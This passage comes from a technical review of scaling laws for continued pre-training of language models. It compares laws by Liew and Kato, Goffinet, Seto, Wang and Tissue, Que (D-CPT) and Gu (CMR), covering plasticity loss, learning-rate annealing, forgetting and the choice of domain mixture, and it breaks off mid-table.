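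Liew and Kato looked for a crossover in their model-growth runs and found no clear evidence of one. They enlarged models from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and trained them on up to 258 billion more tokens. After 148 billion, the model with D1 = 74 billion led the one with D1 = 9 billion by 0.008. By 258 billion, the longer-trained model's lead had halved to 0.004, so the curves were converging, as the law predicts. Runs with different random seeds varied by 0.0012 to 0.0016, so a slightly smaller gap would have been hard to distinguish from noise. In models enlarged from 15 to 30 million parameters, noise obscured the differences.

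The last few losses for the larger models also lay slightly above the fitted curve. Liew and Kato tried a variant that caps the effective value of D2, which halved the squared error on those points. The variant also predicts a crossover, but at token counts too large for them to test, and the predicted differences are smaller than the noise.

### Possible causes

Liew and Kato suspected a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn new material after long training. They checked several signs that earlier work had linked to it. The overall size of the parameters and the variability of the training loss showed no clear trend with D1. A measure of the loss's curvature around the trained parameters correlated only roughly with D1. Only the gradient norm, the overall size of the signal that drives each parameter update, showed a clear trend. Liew and Kato headline this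 finding as larger gradients in overtrained models, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the gradients as decreasing with D1, so the direction of the trend is uncertain. Even if the direction were clear, a correlation would not establish the cause.

They also offer a toy model in which the features a network can learn are arranged in a tree, with deeper features harder to reach and exponentially rarer. Across the whole tree, the frequency of the k-th most common feature then falls as k^−(1+α). A learner memorizes each feature the first time it appears, so its loss is proportional to the chance that the next example contains an unseen feature. After D examples, that chance is about D^(−α/(1+α)), so the loss follows a power law in D.

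In this picture, the exponent depends only on how quickly feature frequencies fall. It would shrink after longer pre-training only if more of what remains to be learned lay in rare features. That is plausible, since a long first stage would already have covered the common ones, but this account describes an idealized learner and is not a measurement of a language model.

### Forecasting for a much longer first stage

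Goffinet and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, tested whether short first stages of training can predict the results of a long one. They measured the length of the first stage in tokens per parameter, P = D1/N. They trained models of 241 million to 8.1 billion parameters first on English and Arabic, then on French mixed with some of the old text. They fitted their scaling laws at P = 15 and P = 31, then predicted the losses at P = 279.

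They tried three ways of including P. One adds a term F/P^η, which lowers the floor as pre-training lengthens. Another leaves the floor alone and replaces the exponent β on D2 with

β × (1 − λ × P^ζ / (1 + P^ζ)).

The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so the exponent can never fall below β(1 − λ), whereas in Liew and Kato's law it falls without limit. The third version changes both the floor and the exponent. The team compared these versions with the D-CPT Law, an earlier law for continued pre-training that ignores P. The table gives the average error at P = 279 as a percentage of the loss.

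| What P changes | French | English and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 2.08% | 1.18% |
| Exponent | 1.83% | 2.27% |
| Floor and exponent | 0.67% | 4.65% |
| Nothing (D-CPT Law) | 3.43% | 3.91% |

Ignoring P produces a large error on French. At a loss of 1.8, an error of 3.43 percent is 0.06, about as much as doubling the data often lowers the loss. Including P in both places reduces the error to 0.01. But the version that is most accurate on French is the least accurate of the four on the original languages, so the experiment doesn't show where P belongs.

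The design explains part of this instability. Two values of P yield only two measured floors and two measured slopes, but the formula for the floor has three constants (E, F and η), and so does the formula for the exponent (β, λ and ζ). Many combinations of constants fit equally well at P = 15 and P = 31 but give different forecasts at P = 279, so the forecast depends partly on which combination the optimizer finds. Goffinet and colleagues also let ζ take either sign, and a negative ζ would make the exponent rise with P, so a good forecast from this law does not prove that longer pre-training slows later learning.

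Adding 20 measurements from the smallest model at P = 279 reduced the error on English and Arabic to 0.90 percent for the version that changes only the exponent, and brought all three versions within 0.9 percent on French. When the team fitted the D-CPT Law directly to the French runs at P = 279, the law's average error was 0.16 percent. A law without D1 can therefore describe heavily trained base models well if its constants are fitted to such models.

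### A law for splitting one model into specialists

Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, included D1 in their scaling law because they had to choose its value. The Apple team trains one model on D1 tokens of general web text, copies it, and continues training each copy on D2 tokens from a different part of the same corpus. With 16 specialists, this takes D1 + 16 × D2 tokens in total. A token in the shared stage benefits all 16 models, so splitting is worthwhile only once a specialist token lowers the loss on its own domain at least 16 times as much as another general token would.

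Their law, in the notation used here, is

L = E0 + E_Δ + A / (D2^a + c × D1^b) + B/N^κ.

The data term weights the two training stages and adds them. General tokens contribute to learning the domain at their own rate, set by b and c. The rectified law of Lin and colleagues has the same form, but with a fixed amount of prior knowledge in place of c × D1^b. Both laws stay finite when D2 is zero.

E_Δ is an extra floor for models without enough specialist training:

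E_Δ = E_p / ((1 + (N/N_s)^γ1) × (1 + (D2/D_s)^γ2)).

It shrinks as the model grows or as D2 increases. Seto and colleagues included it because a model of limited size cannot learn everything in a broad corpus, however long it trains. In a small experiment that illustrates this limit, they gave a 12.9-million-parameter model two lists of 80,000 invented phone-book entries each. When the lists had nothing in common and training was short, accuracy was highest when joint training took up 20 to 40 percent of the budget before the model split into two. More joint training lowered accuracy because one small model could not hold both lists. When the lists were identical, more joint training was always better.

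The team required the law to meet three conditions:

- Unlimited general training leads to a different floor from unlimited specialist training.
- The law becomes an ordinary Chinchilla-type law when either stage is absent.
- Unlimited specialist training leads to the same floor whatever D1 was.

They then tested the law by extrapolation, on models from 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters. In the easiest test, they fitted it to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and predicted losses at 2.7 billion. In the next test, they also withheld the upper half of the range of D1, and in the hardest, they withheld the upper half of the range of D2 as well. They also refitted Liew and Kato's law to the same runs. R² is the share of the variation in loss that a law explains.

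| Withheld from the fit | Runs fitted / predicted | Mean error in loss | R², Seto and colleagues | R², Liew and Kato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 652 / 144 | 0.012 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Also high D1 | 347 / 449 | 0.021 | 0.982 | 0.946 |
| Also high D2 | 156 / 640 | 0.023 | 0.979 | 0.953 |

In the hardest test, Liew and Kato's law left more than twice as much variation unexplained as the Apple law. The Apple law has twelve constants and the other has seven, but extra constants don't guarantee better extrapolation, so the result still counts in the Apple law's favour. The comparison also suited the Apple law because every specialist domain was a subset of the pre-training corpus, as that law assumes. Liew and Kato moved from web pages to code and mathematics, and no one has compared the two laws on a change of that kind.

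The law was also useful for planning how to divide a training budget. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a total budget of 720 billion tokens, the best choice under the law was to use 340 billion tokens for shared training, which leaves about 24 billion for each specialist. On five outside domains, including legal texts and scientific papers, the specialists' perplexity was on average about 9 percent lower than that of a single model trained on the whole budget.

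### Slower learning or a head start?

The two laws explain the same observation differently. In Liew and Kato's law, long pre-training permanently lowers the exponent on new data. In the Apple law, the exponent a never changes, but the curve looks flat at first because the general tokens have already reduced some of the loss. The measured slope equals a times the new text's share of the denominator, D2^a / (D2^a + c × D1^b).

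Suppose a = b = 0.3 and c = 1. After 10 billion new tokens, the measured slope is 0.10 for a base model with 100 billion first-stage tokens and 0.06 for one with a trillion. But the second model's slope rises to 0.15 after a trillion new tokens and keeps rising towards 0.3. An experimenter who measured only a limited range of D2 could therefore mistake the head start from pre-training for a lower exponent.

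The laws differ most where the data is thinnest.

| Law | Loss after unlimited new text | Can longer pre-training raise the loss on the new text? |
|---|---|---|
| Liew and Kato | E, the same for every base model while the exponent stays positive | Yes, beyond the crossover |
| Goffinet and colleagues, floor and exponent | Lower for base models with more pre-training | Yes, for some constants |
| Seto and colleagues | E0 for a very large model's data and floor terms, whatever D1 was | No |

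Liew and Kato's law has a constant floor, E, apart from a separate term for model size. In the Apple law, the floor falls from E0 + E_Δ to E0 as D2 grows, so estimates from early measurements would be too high. In both laws, the effect of D1 disappears as D2 grows without limit, whereas the floor term in Goffinet and colleagues' law preserves the benefit of D1 permanently. Deciding between the Apple law and Liew and Kato's would take runs on unfamiliar text, with D2 several times D1 and base models with different amounts of earlier training. The curves would steepen and merge without crossing under the Apple law, but would cross under Liew and Kato's.

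### When longer pre-training does harm

In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues found a case that the Apple law cannot describe. Small models with one million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did worse on Python if they had been pre-trained than if they had been trained on Python alone, an effect called ossification. The deficit remained even with 10 or 100 times the data that a from-scratch model needs to get within 1 percent of its best loss. Pre-training therefore seems to have raised the loss floor, which neither Liew and Kato's law nor the Apple law allows D1 to do. Hernandez and colleagues cautioned that they had used settings tuned for training from scratch on English, that better tuning might have removed the deficit, and that large models might behave differently.

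Newer evidence suggests that larger models also get worse at learning from new tokens, but later in training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters for up to 48 cycles. Each cycle went through eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how quickly the loss fell.

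Earlier training at first helped models learn Vietnamese, then began to hurt. In the smallest models, learning got worse right after the first cycle. In the 83-million-parameter model, learning got worse only after the seventh cycle, at 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Larger models took more tokens to reach this point, but the number of tokens grew more slowly than model size, so a larger model would reach it at fewer tokens per parameter. Extending that trend from 314 million parameters to 8 billion is a long extrapolation. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found the effect in models trained on all the languages at once, so abrupt switches between languages are not its only cause. Like Liew and Kato, they could not identify a mechanism.

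In the continued pre-training experiments in *FIRE* (2026), a longer first stage also led to a higher final validation loss. Resetting all the parameters was even worse, because the lost knowledge outweighed the regained plasticity. A partial reset designed to keep the useful structure avoided most of the damage. A base model that has lost some ability to learn can therefore still be a better starting point than random parameters.

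Springer and colleagues found that more pre-training can harm a model of ordinary size, though their second stage was instruction fine-tuning rather than continued pre-training. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an openly documented one-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training was better than the one with 2.3 trillion. Afterward, it scored up to 3 percent lower on the instruction-following test, and its performance on general benchmarks fell to about the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

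Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more fragile. When they added random noise of fixed strength to the parameters of small models, the damage to the loss grew steadily with the length of pre-training. A simplified network shows why this can happen. It learns features in order of strength, σ1 > σ2 > …, and learning the n-th one lowers the loss by σn². Under noise of variance γ² in a network of width d, that feature also adds an expected error of 2dγ²σn. Once σn falls below 2dγ², each new feature raises the expected loss more than it lowers it. Because the network learns the strong features first, the harm appears late in training, though it appears sooner when the noise is larger.

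Fine-tuning disturbs a model's parameters much as noise does, and the learning rate controls how strongly. Even when Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each small model, very long pre-training raised perplexity on two classification tasks. When they fine-tuned on Python and mathematics, very long pre-training instead worsened performance on the original web text. These results only partly support Liew and Kato's crossover, because they show that too much pre-training can harm the final model, but much of the harm is to abilities it had before fine-tuning.

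D1 is also an incomplete record of how a base model was trained. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared nine one-billion-parameter models that differed in learning rate and in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay gave better results after fine-tuning, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards. None of the laws for D1 has a variable for such settings, so two base models with the same size and token count may still need different constants.

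## Distribution shift, learning rate and forgetting

Two continued pre-training runs with the same base model, corpus and token count can end at very different losses, because the effect of a token depends on the learning rate when the model trains on it. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) trained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of general web text, then on 21 billion more. The last 2.1 billion of those 21 billion tokens came from web pages about mathematics. The paper repeated the second stage with the same data plan and varied only the learning rate. The middle column of the table follows from the schedules it used.

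| Learning rate in the second stage | Average rate on the mathematics, as a share of the peak | Final loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 1.542 |
| Constant until the last 400 steps, then falling | 80% | 1.516 |
| Falling from the start of the mathematics | 51% | 1.539 |
| Falling from the start of the second stage | 7% | 1.679 |

The best learning-rate schedule gave a loss 0.163 lower than the worst. Increasing the mathematics text from 2.1 to 10 billion tokens, with the best schedule tested at each amount, lowered the loss by only 0.147. In the worst run, the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by the time the mathematics began, so the model made only small updates in response to it. But the highest average rate did not give the lowest loss, because lowering the rate near the end of training also reduces the loss. In all 19 comparisons of this kind, the best schedule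 tested kept the rate high after the new text began and lowered it only towards the end.

The learning rate also determined which order of text worked best. When the rate fell throughout the second stage, the researchers got a lower loss, 1.611, by starting the mathematics halfway through and mixing it with general text. When the rate was constant, a final block of pure mathematics worked better. Their simplified mathematical model suggests this is because, at a constant rate, the mathematics produces equally large updates wherever it comes, but placing it last removes more of the noise left by earlier updates. In the model, earlier mathematics produces larger updates when the rate is falling.

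### How the learning rate bends a loss curve

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, put both effects into a formula for training on a single kind of text. Annealing means lowering the learning rate. In the notation used here, the loss at any step is

L = E + A/S^α − C × Q.

S is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, roughly the total distance the parameters have moved. When the learning rate and batch size are constant, S is proportional to the token count, and the first two terms form an ordinary power law in token count with a floor.

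Q, the annealing area, captures the extra fall in loss when the rate declines. If η_i is the learning rate at step i, then

m_i = 0.999 × m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i), and Q is the sum of all m_i.

Each cut in the learning rate therefore adds to Q gradually, mostly over the next few thousand steps, and each increase subtracts from it. Tissue and colleagues compare training to sliding down a channel. At a high rate, the model swings between the walls as it descends, and lowering the rate makes the swings smaller.

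They fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. It then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs under other schedules with a mean error of about 0.2 percent. One of those schedules raised the rate several times, which neither of the fitted runs had done. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) fitted a more theoretical law to one schedule, and that law also predicted the curves for two others.

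Suppose a model has trained on 80 billion tokens at a constant peak learning rate of 0.0002, in batches of 4 million tokens. With the fitted constants E = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.55 and C = 0.411, its predicted loss is 2.828. It then trains on five more blocks of 20 billion tokens each from the same source, so there is no distribution shift.

| Block | Learning rate | Loss at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
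| 1 | Constant at the peak | 2.805 | −0.023 |
| 2 | Falls steadily to a tenth of the peak | 2.736 | −0.069 |
| 3 | Constant at a tenth | 2.720 | −0.016 |
| 4 | Constant at a tenth | 2.718 | −0.002 |
| 5 | Returns to the peak over 500 steps, then constant | 2.778 | +0.060 |

A developer who saw only the losses might attribute the drop in block 2 to better text and conclude from block 4 that the corpus was exhausted. If the learning rate had stayed at its peak throughout, block 4 would have lowered the loss by 0.010. The rise in block 5 looks like forgetting, although the model has trained on nothing new.

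Block 5 resembles the start of many continued runs, in which developers raise the learning rate again from the base model's low final value, a step called re-warming. Tissue and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, consider the resulting rise in loss much larger than the change caused by switching to different text. Comparing loss on the old text before and after continued training therefore mixes the two effects. A control run that continues on the old text with the same learning rates can separate them.

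### A law for the old text and the new

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) built their law around such a control in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained models with 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb, which consists of filtered web pages, and then on Knowledge-Pile, which consists of specialist text from public web data. Most of their experiments used the smallest model. During training on Knowledge-Pile, the loss on held-out FineWeb text tended to rise while the loss on held-out Knowledge-Pile text fell.

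They describe each loss curve as starting on one hidden curve and moving toward another. The first is the loss the base model would have had if it had continued training on FineWeb with the same learning rates. The second is the loss of a model trained from scratch on Knowledge-Pile alone. An ordinary continued run produces neither curve, so the team trained extra models to measure them.

Let S0 and Q0 be the summed learning rate and annealing area of the first stage, and S and Q those of continued pre-training. The law is

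L = E + A/(S0 + S)^α − C1 × Q0 − C2 × Q + B × (1 − (1 + kS)^−β).

The curve on the old data, E + A/(S0 + S)^α, treats the second stage as a continuation of the first. As S0 grows, further training lowers this part of the loss by less, so new tokens have a weaker effect even without the falling exponent in Liew and Kato's law.

The two stages have separate annealing coefficients, C1 and C2, because lowering the learning rate can reduce the loss by different amounts on different training text.

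**Distribution shift.** The last term is the departure from the first hidden curve. It is zero when S is zero, changes quickly at first, and levels off at B, with k and β controlling how quickly it changes. Each test set has its own constants. B is positive for the old text and negative for the new text, so training on the same tokens can raise the loss on the old text while lowering it on the new. For FineWeb, B is about 0.265 under the published constants when the second stage contains only Knowledge-Pile.

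An experiment in *FOREVER* (2026) found the same fast-then-slow pattern. As a 0.6-billion-parameter model learned a series of tasks, its loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster at first than later.

### Why the law uses summed learning rates

Wang and colleagues first worked out the shift term with a constant learning rate, as a function of the number of training steps. When the rate fell during the run, the same number of steps produced a smaller shift. Replacing steps with S accounts for this. For example, 5,000 steps give S = 1 at a learning rate of 0.0002 but S = 0.1 at a tenth of that rate, with the same D2. A law based on D2 works when the learning rate and batch size are constant, since S is then proportional to D2.

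*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for S. They trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish until each reached the same Spanish loss. At low learning rates, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps needed to reach that loss was constant. But higher rates made the models forget more English at the same Spanish loss, so S does not capture all of the learning rate's effects.

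Work on supervised fine-tuning offers an explanation for that extra forgetting. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on conversations. Among models that reached the same training loss, those trained with higher learning rates lost more of their general ability. When the researchers lengthened individual update steps, the model's internal representations drifted roughly in proportion to the step's length, while the loss fell by less and less per unit of length, so large steps cause more drift for the same improvement.

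S also leaves out the batch size. Doubling the batch size doubles D2 but leaves S unchanged, so constants fitted at one batch size need to be checked before they are used at another.

### How well the law fits

The law has eight fitted constants for each test set. For runs with two common schedules, it explained 99.4 percent of the variation in loss on FineWeb and 99.9 percent on Knowledge-Pile. These fits include the first stage of training, where the loss changes a lot, so the high percentages are only a weak test of the shift term.

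The team then predicted the losses under learning-rate schedules they had left out of the fit. One schedule continued without re-warming, and another raised the rate to a tenth of its first-stage peak, then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. The plotted predictions follow the measured losses closely, but the paper gives no numerical error for this test. The test is still more demanding than fitting one curve, because the constants had to work for learning rates not used in the fit.

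For a published base model, a developer usually doesn't know S0, the final learning rate or the exact pre-training text. Wang and colleagues had to work around this when they continued pre-training Llama-3.2-1B on legal documents. They estimated S0 as another constant, assumed that the original learning rate had ended at zero, and used a public web corpus in place of the original text. They then fitted the early steps and predicted the later ones, and in the plots the predictions again closely matched the results.

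Wang and colleagues report that the shift term was nearly the same for different starting checkpoints and for all three model sizes. By contrast, Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less and that models with longer pre-training forgot more. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also found less forgetting in larger models after continued pre-training on code or mathematics. Marek's findings may be compatible with Wang's, because Marek's team compared models that had reached the same loss on the new text, whereas Wang's compared them after equal amounts of training. If a larger model needs less training to reach a given loss, it can forget less by that point even if its shift term is the same.

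### When general performance recovers

Wang and colleagues distinguish three patterns in the loss on the old text. The loss may rise throughout, rise and then fall but stay above its starting value, or rise and then fall below that value. In the third case, continued pre-training eventually improves the model on the old text too. Which pattern occurs depends on how long the base model was trained and how much the new text differs from the old.

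The second hidden curve explains the difference. With enough new text, the old-text loss approaches that of a model trained only on the new text, a level Wang and colleagues call the critical point. If the base model's old-text loss is above the critical point, further training can bring the loss back down to where it started, and the number of steps this takes is the turning length. A run that stops sooner shows the second pattern. If the base model's loss is already below the critical point, the turning length is infinite because no amount of further training on the new text restores the original loss.

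At a constant learning rate, the law turns this into a simple condition. The old-text loss starts at E + A/S0^α and ends at E + B, so it can recover only if

S0 < (A/B)^(1/α).

The published constants for the FineWeb loss are A = 0.480 and α = 0.51. With B = 0.265, the limit on first-stage training is S0 = 3.2, or about 64 billion tokens at the team's peak learning rate and batch size. After a longer first stage, a complete switch to Knowledge-Pile would permanently raise the FineWeb loss. Mixing in old text raises the limit by reducing B.

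The claim about endless training is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and no finite run can confirm it. It also concerns the average loss, which can hide losses and recoveries of particular knowledge. In experiments on learning new facts, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found a collapse that was deeper at higher learning rates but reversed once the model had learned those facts. Changing the learning rate and batch size shifted the step at which the collapse was deepest by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point stayed nearly the same. An evaluation in the middle of such a run would overstate the lasting damage.

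Wang and colleagues approximate the loss on text from neither source as a weighted sum of the old-text and new-text losses. Loss rises on test sets that resemble FineWeb and falls on those that resemble Knowledge-Pile. They caution that the approximation may fail for highly specialised corpora.

### Loss potential

The learning rate at the end of the first stage also affects how much the model can gain from the new tokens. Wang and colleagues define a base model's loss potential as its final learning rate divided by its peak rate, which is 1 if the rate never fell and 0 if it fell to zero. Annealing can still lower the loss of a model with high loss potential.

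Base models with higher loss potential reached a lower loss on Knowledge-Pile, both with and without re-warming. The comparison with re-warming is fairer because it brings every model to the same learning rate. Without re-warming, each continued run started at its base model's final rate, so models with high loss potential made larger updates in the second stage. Under the law, the benefit arises mainly because C2 is often larger than C1 for the new text, so lowering the learning rate reduces the new-text loss more during continued pre-training than during the initial pre-training. The team recommends that developers publish a version of their base model from before annealing.

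*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that decaying the learning rate improves pre-training results but makes the model less adaptable during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues, who also studied fine-tuning, found that decay leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss, where small parameter changes raise the loss more, and that this increases forgetting. The effect may not be universal. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses the annealing area to model continued training on text and images, but found that annealing in the first stage made a negligible difference.

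### Predicting the learning rate from the starting loss

A developer still has to choose a learning rate before starting. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict the best rate and batch size from the planned computing budget and the base model's starting state. To describe that state, the paper converts the model's loss on the new corpus into "equivalent compute", the amount of computation needed to reach the same loss by training from scratch on that corpus.

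The method begins with small models trained on the new corpus at various learning rates and batch sizes. These runs show which settings reach each loss most cheaply, and how loss falls with computation C:

L = E + a/C^γ.

Solving for C at the base model's starting loss gives its equivalent compute,

C_pre = (a / (L_start − E))^(1/γ).

The team adds the computation planned for continued pre-training and reads off the best settings for the total. As total computation increases, the best learning rate falls and the best batch size grows.

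Their 55-billion-token corpus was 82 percent general text, 9 percent mathematics and 9 percent code. They fitted the law on models with 100 and 500 million parameters and tested it on two larger ones, a standard 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 3 billion here).

The 8-billion-parameter model had trained on 6 trillion tokens, but its equivalent compute was only a third of the compute planned for the new corpus. Those 6 trillion tokens therefore counted as only about 18 billion tokens of continued pre-training. Such a large discount is surprising for a corpus that is mostly general text. Part of it may come from extrapolating a curve fitted to much smaller models.

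The predicted settings gave the highest average benchmark scores of those tested, though often by small margins. With them, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.3, compared with 47.6 at ten times the predicted learning rate and 51.0 to 51.1 with three milder changes. The mixture-of-experts model scored 57.9, compared with 57.7 for the next-best settings. Zhou and colleagues estimate that their method used 92 percent less computation than searching nine settings on the 8-billion-parameter model itself, and 73 percent less for the mixture-of-experts model. The predicted batch sizes, 768 and 1,600, are far above the 64 to 256 tried on the small models, so the tests do involve extrapolation.

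They give less support to equivalent compute itself. Replacing it with the full compute of the original pre-training lowered the average score by only 0.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the other. Ignoring the original pre-training lowered it by 0.9 and 1.7 points. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, the run that ignored the original pre-training used a batch size of 256, while the published formula gives about 740 without that stage and 770 with it. The 0.9-point difference therefore cannot be attributed to equivalent compute alone.

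Equivalent compute also depends on the learning rate at which the first stage ended, because annealing lowers the starting loss. In the constructed example above, the annealed model has trained on 120 billion tokens by the end of block 2. A model kept at the peak rate would need about 246 billion to reach the same loss. Estimating the annealed model's training from a curve of constant-rate runs would therefore give about twice the true amount.

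## The share of domain text in the training mixture

In continued pre-training, developers usually mix the domain text with general text of the kind the base model learned from, so that the model forgets less. This practice is called replay. D2 then counts both domain and general tokens, and the result depends on their ratio as well as their total. Two scaling laws from 2024 add this ratio as a variable. Both predict a lower domain loss when more of the mixture is domain text, but their predictions differ on how the general loss changes during training.

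### The D-CPT Law

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, continued the pre-training of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters. The name stands for domain-specific continual pre-training. They used six domains (code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and Chinese medical text) and mixed each with Dolma, a large public corpus, in nine ratios from all general text to all domain text. Each run lasted up to 26 billion tokens, and they measured the loss every 0.13 billion. Their law is

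L = E + A/N^α + B × r^η/D2^β + C/(r + ε)^γ.

Here r is the training mixture's share of the type of text on which the loss is measured. Each domain therefore has two fits, one relating domain loss to the domain share and one relating general loss to the general share. The small constant ε keeps the last term finite when r is zero.

When the share r is fixed, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. Changing r changes the loss floor, through the term C/(r + ε)^γ, and the coefficient of the data term, B × r^η. A larger share increases the data term because all runs from one base model start at the same loss, and those that end lower must fall further. Que and colleagues constrained the constants so that the total loss always falls as r rises.

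Averaged over the six domains, the law explained 99.7 percent of the variation in general loss and 98.0 percent in domain loss. When fitted to two model sizes and used to predict the third, it explained 97.1 and 95.2 percent. For mixture ratios left out of the fit, it explained 99.6 and 97.2 percent.

The law also implies that a run with 20 percent domain text cannot reach the loss that a run with 50 percent approaches, however long it trains. Experiments of 26 billion tokens are too short to confirm this. The losses come from checkpoints taken as the learning rate fell, so the data term includes some of the effect of annealing.

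### Can one effective token count stand for a mixture?

A simpler approach would keep the Chinchilla law and replace D2 with an effective token count, in which a general token counts as some fraction of a domain token. Que and colleagues compared five formulas, including one close to this. All five begin with E + A/N^α.

| Remaining terms | Constants | R², general loss | R², domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
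| B/D2^β + C/(r + ε)^γ | 8 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| (B/D2^β + C/(r + ε)^γ)^η | 9 | 0.996 | 0.978 |
| B × r^η/D2^β + C/(r + ε)^γ (D-CPT Law) | 9 | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| B × b^r/D2^β + C/c^r | 8 | 0.994 | 0.978 |
| B/(r × D2 + (1 − r) × σ)^β | 6 | 0.950 | 0.951 |

The effective-count formula left about 15 times as much variation in general loss unexplained as the D-CPT Law did, and more than twice as much in domain loss. Having fewer constants doesn't justify the poorer fit, because the formula also did worst on model sizes left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.684 for general loss. The other four formulas performed similarly. Even the one at the top of the table, in which share and token count act independently, comes within half a percentage point of the D-CPT Law.

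Que and colleagues observed that loss falls faster with D2 when the share is higher, which explains why the effective count failed. If raising the share were equivalent to adding tokens, the run would be on a flatter part of the same curve, and its loss would fall more slowly.

As printed, the formula gives general tokens a fixed allowance, (1 − r) × σ, regardless of how many the run contains, which is not quite a discount. When D2 is below σ, a higher share of domain text raises the predicted loss, so σ must be below 0.13 billion tokens, where the first measurement was taken. But once D2 is several times σ, the formula predicts slower learning at higher shares, contrary to the observations. With β = 0.3 and equal parts of each text, this happens at about 8σ, or 1 billion tokens.

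The comparison therefore rejects one formula and leaves a better one untested. Suppose the effective count also included a head start P from the base model's earlier training, much as the law of Seto and colleagues does:

B/(P + r × D2 + (1 − r) × σ × D2)^β.

Every run would then start at the same loss, and loss would fall faster in runs with more domain text until their new effective tokens exceeded P/β. This matches the trends Que and colleagues observed.

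Their music experiment is harder to reconcile with any effective count. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter model on mixtures that each contained 5 billion tokens of music, varying only the amount of general text. The fitted law predicted that 73.2 percent music would be best, and the measured music loss was lowest there, at 0.7309. The run with 20 percent music had 20 billion general tokens instead of 1.8 billion, yet its loss was higher, at 0.7486. If general tokens had zero or positive value, the longer run should have done at least as well. An effective count would have to give general tokens a positive value at first and a negative value later.

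The exact optimum is uncertain. The measured loss drops by 0.008 between 71 and 73.2 percent music, which is almost half the difference in loss between the best and worst mixtures. A drop that large from such a small change in the mixture is probably noise.

### Predicting a new domain

Fitting the law took about 150,000 hours of GPU time, so Que and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to cover a new domain. Their cross-domain version adds a term F/K^μ, where K is a learnability coefficient:

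K = w1/k1 + w2 × k2.

The quantity k1 is the domain's validation loss near the start of continued pre-training, and k2 is the drop in that loss over the first 5,000 steps, or about 0.66 billion tokens. A short run is enough to measure both, and it takes about 1 percent of the usual compute.

They fitted this version on four domains and predicted the loss on the other two, repeating this for all 15 possible splits. It explained 98.9 percent of the variation in general loss and 86.1 percent in domain loss. With k1 or k2 alone, it explained only 59 percent of the variation in domain loss, so a developer needs to know both where the loss starts and how fast it is falling.

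The added term changes only the floor, so every domain shares the same exponents and data coefficient, although Barnett's small experiments found different exponents for different corpora. Four domains also give only four floors for estimating how the floor depends on K, which may be too few to predict the floor for a domain unlike any of them.

### The critical mixture ratio

In *CMR Scaling Law*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied how much domain text a model can be trained on before its general ability declines. They pre-trained four models, from 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. They then continued pre-training for 20 billion tokens on financial text mixed with new text from the original distribution, keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up.

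The finance loss fell throughout. In mixtures with enough replay, the general loss rose at first and then began to fall. Gu and colleagues call a domain share feasible if the general loss ends no more than 0.05 above its starting value and a weighted sum of the two losses starts to fall before the token budget runs out. They gave the general loss a weight of 100 to 7,000, so in practice the second condition requires the general loss to have passed its peak. The critical mixture ratio (CMR) is the largest feasible share.

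To locate the peak, they fitted the change in general loss at each share with two power terms of opposite sign:

ΔL = a1 × T^s1 + a2 × T^s2 + b,

where T is D2 in units of 0.2 billion tokens. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak,

T = (−a1 × s1 / (a2 × s2))^(1/(s2 − s1)).

For the 460-million-parameter model with 25 percent finance text, the published constants are a1 = 0.14030, s1 = 0.51526, a2 = −0.13758 and s2 = 0.51836. The peak calculated from these constants is at T = 80, or 16 billion tokens. The table below shows the peaks calculated the same way for the other mixtures, along with the measured finance losses.

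| Finance share | General loss peaks at | Rise in general loss after 20 billion tokens | Finance loss after 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8 billion tokens | 0.004 | |
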